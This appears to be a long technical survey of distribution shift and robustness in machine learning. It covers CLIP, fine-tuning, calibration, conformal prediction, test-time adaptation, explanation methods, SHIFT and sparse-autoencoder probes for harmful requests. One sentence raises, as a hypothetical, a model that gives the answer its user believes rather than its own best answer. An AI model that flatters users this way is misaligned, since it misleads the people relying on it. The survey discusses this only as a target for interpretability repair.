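| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. Accuracy on photographs did not fall, so the drop was not due to generally worse data. The relative loss changed little as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. This reverses the conclusion of the 2023 paper, at least for renditions, because most of the apparent generalisation came from training on the same style with other content.

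Two of their results still support training on large datasets. The model trained only on photographs kept CLIP's full effective robustness to new kinds of photographs, and models that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But these results don't support the hope that a large enough collection of one kind of image will prepare a model for another.

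CLIP's developers had said much the same. CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, fewer than a very simple classifier that used raw pixels, and its training data contained almost no similar images. The developers called it "a naive assumption" that broad training would make all data effectively familiar. A later benchmark, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), also found that CLIP was not robust to artificial distortions or deliberate attacks.

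### When nobody outside knows the training data

A test set is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set. Sketches were out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet, where at least 0.4% of images are renditions. In LAION the figure is at least 7.9%, so the same sketches are familiar to models trained on it. Establishing this took a publicly searchable dataset and thousands of hand-made labels. Even then, deciding what counted as a rendition was partly a matter of judgement, since a photograph of a tattooed arm, for example, contains a drawing.

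Outsiders cannot do this work for a model whose developer keeps the training data secret, as OpenAI did with CLIP's. They can write new test questions after training has ended, which rules out exact copies in the training data. But the new questions may still resemble that data, as when a new drawing is in a style the model has seen many times. A good score could therefore mean either that the model copes with new conditions or that the conditions were not new to it, and these explanations lead to different predictions about how it will handle the next change.

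### What fine-tuning can undo

Broad models often need further training for a particular job, called fine-tuning. Zero-shot CLIP, which has had no fine-tuning, was right less than 30% of the time on some specialised tasks, such as recognising animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. But fine-tuning uses narrower data, which can bring back the problems that broad data had solved.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and measured its accuracy there and on five shifted versions. They also tried a simple remedy, which is to average the parameters of the model before fine-tuning (θ₀) and after it (θ₁):

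θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned, last layer only | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Averaged (all layers, α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning gained almost ten points on ImageNet but lost almost five under changed conditions. The averaged model did better than both the original and the fine-tuned model on both measures, with no extra training. This is surprising because averaging two separately trained networks normally produces a useless one. It seems to work here because fine-tuning starts from the original model and stays close to it. A developer who tested only on ImageNet would have missed the danger, because two learning rates gave results within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart under changed conditions.

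The two-cue classifier shows that the remedy is not guaranteed to work. Suppose a broadly trained version ignores the marker, with coefficients of 1.386 for the opacity and 0 for the marker, and fine-tuning at the original hospital restores the marker's coefficient to 2.944. Averaging with α = 0.5 gives the marker 1.472, which still outweighs the opacity. When the two cues conflict, the diagnosis follows the opacity only if α is below 0.47, but choosing α using test images from the original hospital would lead to a higher value.

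### Foundation models for tables and satellite images

In other fields, tests from 2026 give little sign that broad training automatically makes models robust. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine such models on three TableShift datasets, and all of them lost accuracy after the shifts. Models trained on real tables scored higher than models trained on artificial ones, but their accuracy fell by about as much, so their advantage came from fitting the familiar data better. Training on more tables cannot supply missing information about the cause of a shift, such as local prices that nobody recorded.

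*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes EarthShift, a satellite-image benchmark on which the performance of eight specialised foundation models fell by roughly 15 to 20% in new regions, with new sensors or in later periods. They were no more robust than models trained on ordinary photographs. *Beyond Accuracy* also ran its own tests on distorted images. Models trained on satellite images were more overconfident than those trained on ordinary photographs, meaning their confidence exceeded their accuracy by more, in all 15 combinations of distortion and severity. The reason is unclear, since the two groups may also have differed in how their developers altered images during training.

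### Language models and agents

Besides unusual text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists new laws, new software tools, longer documents and changes in how people phrase their instructions as changed conditions for a language model. A model can do well on a benchmark that resembles its training data and still fail when the user's goal or the form of the interaction changes, such as when patients describe their own symptoms instead of answering exam questions. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), large-scale training has generally improved robustness, but shifts to very long inputs and conversations with many turns remain difficult for modern language models.

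Models trained on very broad data can handle some new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games that give the player no instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% for leading models at the test's release in March 2026, and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. However, the format was already public by then, and developers may have trained their models on similar games.

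The September result also depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's input and memory. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context. A company that deploys the model with different software can't assume it will get either score.

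Average scores also don't show how reliable an agent is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time, and the much shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. As a hypothetical example, consider a model that completes four-hour tasks half of the time, and whose odds of success double each time the task length is halved. Its odds would rise from one to one on four-hour tasks to four to one, or 80%, on one-hour tasks. It would reach 95% reliability only on tasks that take less than 13 minutes. The four-hour figure is useful for judging what the model is capable of, but someone who has to rely on each result needs one of the shorter figures. All of these figures describe the test's own tasks, and a shift away from those tasks could lower them further.

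### Robots that meet a changed scene

Robot models give some of the most direct evidence of how models behave when conditions change, because researchers can alter a simulated scene one feature at a time. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) builds on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many models now score close to 100%. It reports that robots controlled by high-scoring models still made the grasping movement when the object they were supposed to pick up was removed, and moved almost exactly as before when the instruction was replaced with meaningless symbols.

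They defined 22 changes that are in place before the robot starts and 20 that happen while it is working. The first group includes moving or recolouring objects, shifting the camera, placing an obstacle in the robot's path, starting the arm in a different position and rewording the instruction. The second includes moving the object or its destination in the middle of the task, blocking the view, dropping or delaying camera images, and disturbing the arm. They then tested 17 models on eight tasks. The table shows five of them:

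| Model | Success on unchanged tasks | Changed before the start | Changed mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

Across all 17 models, success fell by an average of about 32 percentage points for changes made before the task and 26.5 points for changes made during it. The standard score predicted these losses poorly. FastWAM beat π0.5 by 4.5 points on unchanged tasks but did worse than π0.5 under both kinds of change.

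The averages combine very different results. Rewording the instruction did little harm, but given how the models behaved with meaningless instructions, some of that stability may come from ignoring the words. One change to how the robot's actions were carried out left 15 of the 17 models with a success rate of 5% or less. Timing also mattered, but its effect depended on what changed. LingBot-VA succeeded more often when the destination moved before the task started (56.7%) than when it moved mid-task (29.2%), but less often when the camera changed before the start (6.3%) than when it changed mid-task (60.8%).

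Success rates fell further when changes were combined. Five models each succeeded at least 69.6% of the time under certain single changes, but only 9.2% to 12.9% of the time when two or three of these occurred together. If the failures were independent, π0.5 would have succeeded about 65% of the time under one pair of changes, but its success rate was 12.5%. However, five quite different models all had success rates near one in eight, and the test had eight tasks. The combined changes may have made most of the tasks practically impossible, in which case the result is weaker evidence about the models than it seems.

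More training on the right conditions did help. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of five kinds of change, using eight other tasks with ten demonstrations each. Its average success under those changes on the original test tasks rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the way, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a shifted camera. As with CLIP and drawings, a modest amount of relevant data could help a lot, but someone first had to know which changes to include.

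## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and adapting after release

Developers cannot put every future change into the training data, so a system may also need to recognise unfamiliar conditions after release, as NIST's knowledge limits principle requires. The system can report low confidence in individual cases, and engineers can monitor its inputs as a whole for changes or let the model update itself on new data. The hospital where the marker has stopped working is a hard test for all of these methods, because no single image looks new.

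### Confidence and calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, 80% of the patients to whom it gives an 80% probability of pneumonia should have pneumonia. To measure departures from this, testers sort predictions into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total.

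At the original hospital, the two-cue classifier has an ECE of zero. Its confidence is 98.7% when the cues agree and 82.6% when they conflict, and it is right exactly that often. At the new hospital, it is right on 80% of the images where the cues agree and 20% of those where they conflict. Each group contains half of the images, so the ECE is about 41 percentage points.

Large networks are often overconfident even under familiar conditions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration became worse even as classification errors became rarer, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy. The developer divides all the model's scores by one positive number, chosen on held-out data. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, this does not affect accuracy. Temperature scaling therefore couldn't repair the X-ray classifier,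 even with labels from the new hospital, because it leaves the sign of each score unchanged. The classifier would still be more than 50% confident in the diagnoses that are right only 20% of the time.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared many methods under changed conditions. According to the summary in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), they found that corrections like temperature scaling were inadequate, while ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, stayed better calibrated. An ensemble would not help here, because every member would learn the same rule from the same data. Language models have similar difficulties. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a training method that improved their calibration on unfamiliar question sets, but notes that the problem remains challenging.

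### Detecting unfamiliar inputs one at a time

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. One common score is the model's confidence in its top answer, where low confidence suggests an unfamiliar input. Another is the distance between the network's internal features for the input and those of the nearest class in training. Testers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass.

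Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither confidence nor feature distance measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Low confidence shows that the model does not clearly favour one known label, and a large distance shows that its internal features are unusual. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A distance-based detector had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, confidence-based detectors missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. They also wrongly flagged familiar photographs that showed several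 objects, where more than one label could be right.

One proposed remedy is to train the model to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. This helped it detect most kinds of new object but cut its accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions by more than 10%.

A detector that reliably recognised a new distribution would not show whether the model's answer was wrong. A model may correctly diagnose a slightly brighter X-ray even if the image comes from a new distribution. Li and colleagues suggest that, for images from another hospital, people may prefer a model that handles the change over one that only flags it.

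The X-ray classifier has the opposite problem. Every image at the new hospital shows one of the four combinations of cues in the training data, and even the rarest of these made up 11.5% of the training images. A novelty detector therefore flags nothing, even though the classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%.

### Watching whole batches

The share of images in which the cues conflict rises from 23% at the original hospital to 50% at the new one. A batch of 100 images from the original hospital would rarely contain more than 35 conflicts by chance, so a single batch from the new hospital would usually be enough to raise an alarm. The engineer can detect the change without having any diagnoses or even knowing about the marker, because the model's confidence is 82.6% instead of 98.7% when the cues conflict.

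But the alarm doesn't show how much harm the change has done. It would also go off at the clinic with the poor scanner, and an engineer who then switched off the classifier would remove a tool that is still right 95% of the time.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

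1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its true label.
3. Choose an error target α, and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold q, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. The guarantee is

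1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

or between 90% and 91% here. The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal.

The guarantee holds for any model, although a bad one produces large sets. It requires only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

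The 90% is an average over all cases. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, imagine a group of patients who are 95% white and 5% black. Coverage, the share of cases whose set contains the true label, could be 92% for the white patients and 62% for the black patients and still meet the target overall. In their own tests on skin images, coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for melanoma. They also doubt that the method is much use when there are only two possible answers. A coverage of 90% could mean that 80% of patients get a single correct diagnosis, or that 90% get a set containing both diagnoses, which doesn't help the doctor choose between them.

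For the two-cue classifier, the 90th smallest score is normally 0.174, the score of a correct diagnosis when the cues conflict. Every set then contains only the classifier's own diagnosis. Coverage is 95% at the original hospital and 50% at the new one. The 95% is above the upper limit because many scores are equal.

### Relaxing the assumption

Mehrtens and colleagues found the same kind of failure in the Camelyon17 tissue images. They calibrated their models with images from three hospitals, and coverage fell below its target at two others. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals restored coverage. Recalibration would also restore coverage for the X-ray classifier, but only by returning both diagnoses for at least half of the images, because conformal prediction doesn't change the classifier's underlying rule.

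Weighted conformal prediction needs no new labels if the shift is a covariate shift. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration score by how much more common its input is under the new conditions. They tested this on measurements of aircraft wing noise, with a coverage target of 90%. After an artificial shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases and the weighted version covered 90.8%. The weighted version's coverage varied more between trials because weighting reduces the effective number of calibration cases. The method also needs accurate weights, which the researchers had because they created the shift themselves. The change at the new hospital is not a covariate shift, so even with exact weights and a large calibration set, the threshold would stay at 0.174 and coverage at 50%.

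Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow any kind of shift but accept some loss of coverage. The user fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight. The loss is then at most

Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the probabilities for the whole sequence of cases would change if case i and the new case swapped places. The bound is useful for gradual drift, when recent cases still resemble the next one. For 99 X-rays from the original hospital, each with a weight of 1, every dᵢ is 0.45. The bound then allows coverage at the new hospital to fall from 90% to about 45%, slightly below the actual 50%.

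Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, adjusts the error target after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast αₜ adjusts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which tends to make later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. At the new hospital, αₜ would fall to about 0.05 after some 25 cases. The threshold would then jump to 0.826, so the set would contain both diagnoses whenever the cues conflict, and coverage would return to 90%.

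This works without any assumption about the shift, but it requires the true diagnosis after each prediction. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a period of unnecessarily large sets can offset a run of misses. With these settings, the error rate over T cases is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases.

If no labels arrive, the user could treat the model's own answers as labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) tests a refined version of this idea, which lost less coverage but produced larger prediction sets. The guarantee requires a limit on how much the inputs for each label can change. The simplest version would fail for the X-rays, because it would compare the classifier's diagnoses with themselves and always find agreement.

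The same shift can also harm some models far more than others. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020 and tested them on records from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Standard tests flagged a change in the data for all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage.

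Lee found that the share of total SHAP attribution going to the most important feature was a better predictor of the loss of coverage. The rank correlation between the two was 0.83 for one kind of decision-tree model, but only 0.43 for neural networks. The measure shows how much a model depends on one feature, but not whether the feature is reliable. The safe opacity rule would have a share of 100%.

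### Declining to answer

Instead of returning a set, a system can abstain when its confidence is low and refer the case to a person. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend choosing a confidence threshold λ from labelled data so that, with high probability,

P(answer is correct | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

They warn against answering only when a conformal set contains one label, because conformal prediction does not control accuracy on those cases. With their preferred method, raising the threshold leaves fewer calibration cases above it, and at some point the accuracy that the method can guarantee starts to fall. The method also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases.

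Suppose the X-ray classifier refers every image on which the cues conflict to a doctor, who judges by the opacity alone:

| | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Images that the classifier diagnoses | 77% | 50% |
| Its accuracy on those images | 98.7% | 80% |
| Doctor's accuracy on the referred images | 17.4% | 80% |
| Combined accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Referral raises accuracy at the new hospital from 50% to 80%, although the doctor's workload is more than double that at the original hospital. At the original hospital, referral lowers accuracy from 95% to 80%, because the classifier would have been right on 82.6% of the images it referred. Referring low-confidence cases is therefore justified only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases, and a doctor's average accuracy does not show this.

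### Adapting to unlabelled data

Test-time adaptation changes the model itself as new inputs arrive. The usual method minimises the entropy of the predictions,

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one answer. Tent, an influential version, adjusts only the parameters that rescale and shift the network's internal features. The assumption is that confident predictions are more often correct, so making the model more confident should also make it more accurate.

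The two-cue classifier shows how this adjustment can go wrong. At the new hospital, images with conflicting cues influence the adjustment most because the classifier is less certain about them. It can become more certain only by giving more weight to the marker and less to the opacity. This lowers the entropy, but the diagnoses stay the same and half of them are still wrong.

A more visible failure is collapse, in which the model ends up giving almost every input the same label. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained a network at one Camelyon17 hospital and adapted it to others. They did the same for a classifier of everyday photographs with artificial fog:

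| New data | Label | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | Tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Photographs in heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

They attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. The shift first moves many tumour images into the region of feature space that the network labels normal. Entropy minimisation then raises the network's confidence in these labels and extends them to ambiguous images nearby. When the initial bias was mild, as at hospital 4, adaptation helped.

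*CAMA* (2026) also describes collapse in vision-language models such as CLIP when images are distorted, and *ZeroSiam* (2025) observes that a model can also lower its entropy by inflating all its scores, as in the X-ray example. One proposed remedy, part of the method in *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), is to ignore the least certain inputs. Nielen and colleagues instead divide each input's entropy by the share of inputs that currently get the same label, so that a dominant label cannot take over.

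Averaged over all pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals, the new method raised the accuracy of one network from 87.4% without adaptation to 96.5%. Tent averaged 87.9%, but in many pairs its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The new method did much less for brain scans, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 44.0% with one type of network and fell from 37.2% to 36.5% with another. It would not help the X-ray classifier, which diagnoses pneumonia in half of the patients at the new hospital. That is the correct share, so there is no dominant label to correct.

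### Monitoring when labels are late or missing

A hospital needs confirmed diagnoses to measure a classifier's accuracy after release, and these may take weeks to arrive. Suppose the new hospital examines 20 patients a day and confirms each diagnosis after 30 days. The classifier will have diagnosed 600 patients, about 300 of them incorrectly, before the first confirmation arrives.

In the meantime, engineers can estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, but *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that such estimates also become less reliable when the data shift. The classifier's average confidence is 95% at the original hospital and 91% at the new one, so estimated accuracy would fall by four points instead of the actual 45.

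A warning from batch monitoring is still a good reason to obtain labels sooner. The hospital could have experts check a random sample of cases, and would have to do so regularly if confirmed diagnoses never arrived. The sample should be random because the labels that arrive on their own may be biased. If doctors follow up only the patients that the classifier diagnoses with pneumonia, nobody will learn how many cases it misses. The hospital also needs to store the model version with each prediction so that it can match late diagnoses to the right model.

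The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has started to address both monitoring and updates, mostly through non-binding recommendations. Its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers how and when manufacturers should describe their performance monitoring plans when applying to sell a device, according to an FDA statement quoted by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. The FDA later placed the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance. It has also asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of these devices in use and on the barriers to doing so, the law firm Fenwick reports in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

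A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the company will test them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change to an approved device normally requires a further application, but not if it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to specify and validate changes in advance, then make them exactly as planned. Recalibration with a set number of local labels should fit such a plan fairly easily. Continuous entropy minimisation would be harder to fit, because the manufacturer cannot test in advance every version of the model that incoming images might produce.

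## Using explanations to find and repair reliance on misleading cues

A doctor who cannot retrain the two-cue classifier may still use its diagnoses differently after seeing an explanation. Whether this helps depends on the distribution shift. A doctor who learns that the marker dominates the classifier's decisions, and then judges by the opacity alone, gains 30 percentage points of accuracy at the new hospital but loses 15 at the original one, although the explanation is equally true at both. If the same classifier served many hospitals, ignoring the marker everywhere would raise overall accuracy once more than a third of the images came from hospitals like the new one.

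An explanation can also change while the model stays the same. At the original hospital, SHAP values that preserve the correlation between the cues are 1.807 for the opacity and 2.524 for the marker. At the new hospital, the marker is unrelated to the disease and therefore no longer correlated with the opacity. The same calculation there gives 1.386 and 2.944, which raises the marker's share of the score from 58% to 68%. An engineer tracking these values might conclude that the classifier now relies more on the marker, when only the images have changed.

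### Finding a shortcut nobody suspected

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who does not know what to look for. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class that had it in training, and as sound if each cue moved fewer than 10%.

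They compared heatmaps using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For hand X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from the models that relied on it scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. Heatmaps can therefore help confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. But heatmaps from sound models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal, so a user could easily conclude wrongly that a sound model relies on the tag. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

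A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On those images, the heatmaps from sound and affected models had similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. The heatmaps differed, but that is little help to someone who has only one model, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers for a classifier that relied on a misleading cue:

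| Explanation | Participants without a warning | Participants warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made participants more doubtful, but a rating of 3 does not amount to rejecting the classifier. Participants rejected it only when they had been warned and were shown concept scores. These scores measure how strongly the output depends on a user-defined concept, so someone has to think of the tag before testing for it.

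*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. But a person may not notice a difference that a statistical measure can detect.

### Penalising reliance on forbidden evidence

Once someone knows which evidence is misleading, a developer can train the model not to use it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by making an explanation part of the training objective. An expert marks the features that should not matter, setting Aₙd to 1 if feature d is forbidden in example n and to 0 otherwise. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training then minimises

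prediction error + λ × Σ [ Aₙd × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙd ]²,

where ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. The derivative is the gradient for that feature, so the penalty grows with the model's sensitivity to forbidden evidence. In the X-ray classifier, a large λ pushes the marker's coefficient towards zero, and the best coefficient for the opacity is then still 1.386.

Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Ordinary training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on test images without squares. They report that the penalty overcame the problem. In another test, either of two rules could classify a set of tiny coloured images, and the network always learned the same one under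 ordinary training. Marking the pixels used by that rule as forbidden in 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, made the network learn the other rule, provided that every training step included marked images.

A simpler repair is to erase the forbidden parts from every image. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty because an expert may mark those parts imprecisely. But the penalty depends only on how the network's output responds to small changes in those parts, so the network could still give different outputs for images with and without a marker. Erasing the marker completely would prevent this.

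They also proposed a procedure for when nobody knows which evidence is misleading. The developer trains a model, forbids the features it was most sensitive to, trains another, and repeats until accuracy collapses. An expert then chooses among the models. With the cutoff they often used, a feature is forbidden if its gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one. In the X-ray classifier, the opacity's gradient is 47% as large as the marker's, so the developer forbids only the marker after the first round. The second model uses the opacity, and a third does no better than chance. A radiologist comparing the first two would probably choose the second, even without having suspected the marker beforehand. The procedure would be much harder to use on real X-rays like those of Zech and colleagues, in which many regions could each be used to identify the hospital.

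### Removing features inside a model

Sometimes the training data contain no exceptions to a shortcut. If every patient with pneumonia had a marker and no other patient did, group DRO would have no images to give more weight to. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, designed a repair for this situation called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The repair has four steps:

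1. Use sparse autoencoders to divide the activations into features, and estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's error.
2. Read the passages that activate the most influential features, and judge whether each feature is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still removed.

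Marks and colleagues found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, such as features that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The last column shows how often its answers matched the person's gender, for which 50% is chance:

| Method | Correct profession | Worst group | Match with gender |
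|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

In a concept bottleneck, a rival method, the classifier's only input is how closely a text matches each concept in a named list. SHIFT performed better than this method and came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, which the developer was assumed not to have.

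But an even simpler method does about as well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a forum post, reports that deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" before training gave 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group. That result used an earlier layer of the language model. At the layer Marks and colleagues used, deletion gave only 86.5%. The post also shows that removing ten features from the first stage of the model, which represents individual words, had most of the effect of removing all 55. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that SHIFT could remove a subtler concept that no list of words captures.

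Marks agreed that the task was easier than expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still thinks the approach has a special use in removing a known misleading cue when no labelled data can separate it from the intended one. For example, a model that gives its own best answer and one that gives the answer its user believes may behave identically throughout training. One respondent questioned whether such cases would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

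Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method by Casademunt and colleagues, removes the concept while the model is still learning. The developer finds a direction v in the activations that represents the unwanted concept and, during fine-tuning, replaces each activation h with

h − (h·v) v,

where v has length 1. This deletes the part of h that lies along v, so using the concept cannot reduce the training error. If a broadly trained X-ray classifier ignores the marker, this would stop fine-tuning at the original hospital from making it rely on the marker again. Fine-tuning on images without markers would do the same, so the method is worth its extra cost only for concepts that are hard to delete from the data. The forum post describes the results of this and similar methods on more complex datasets as promising, though the settings were still fairly artificial.

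### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

SHIFT depends on a person judging the features. Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would make classifiers robust without this step, because a classifier that used a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

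They trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activity, to recognise requests for harmful help. The probes used the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open language models. The data included 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from similar sources and 3,850 shifted examples from other collections. The shifted examples included harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises and harmless requests that looked harmful.

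An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and above 0.999 on the shifted ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One with about 20 features did well on familiar examples but clearly worse on the shifted ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

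Part of the reason is that an autoencoder does not rebuild the activations perfectly. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar test examples but by 0.048 on the shifted ones. A developer who checked only familiar data would have seen almost no loss.

The autoencoders did help clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples was a feature that responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers found other differences in formatting and removed them before the final comparison. The cleaning also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts, so the published scores understate the autoencoders' contribution.

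Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached similar conclusions with 113 datasets. Choosing the best method from a set that included autoencoder probes gave no better average results than choosing from ordinary methods alone, including when data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. On eight shifted datasets, autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. The researchers also asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance and discarded the least relevant. Keeping only the top feature improved the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks, but a third task seemed to need all eight. Simple methods could also find misleading patterns in data, for example by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

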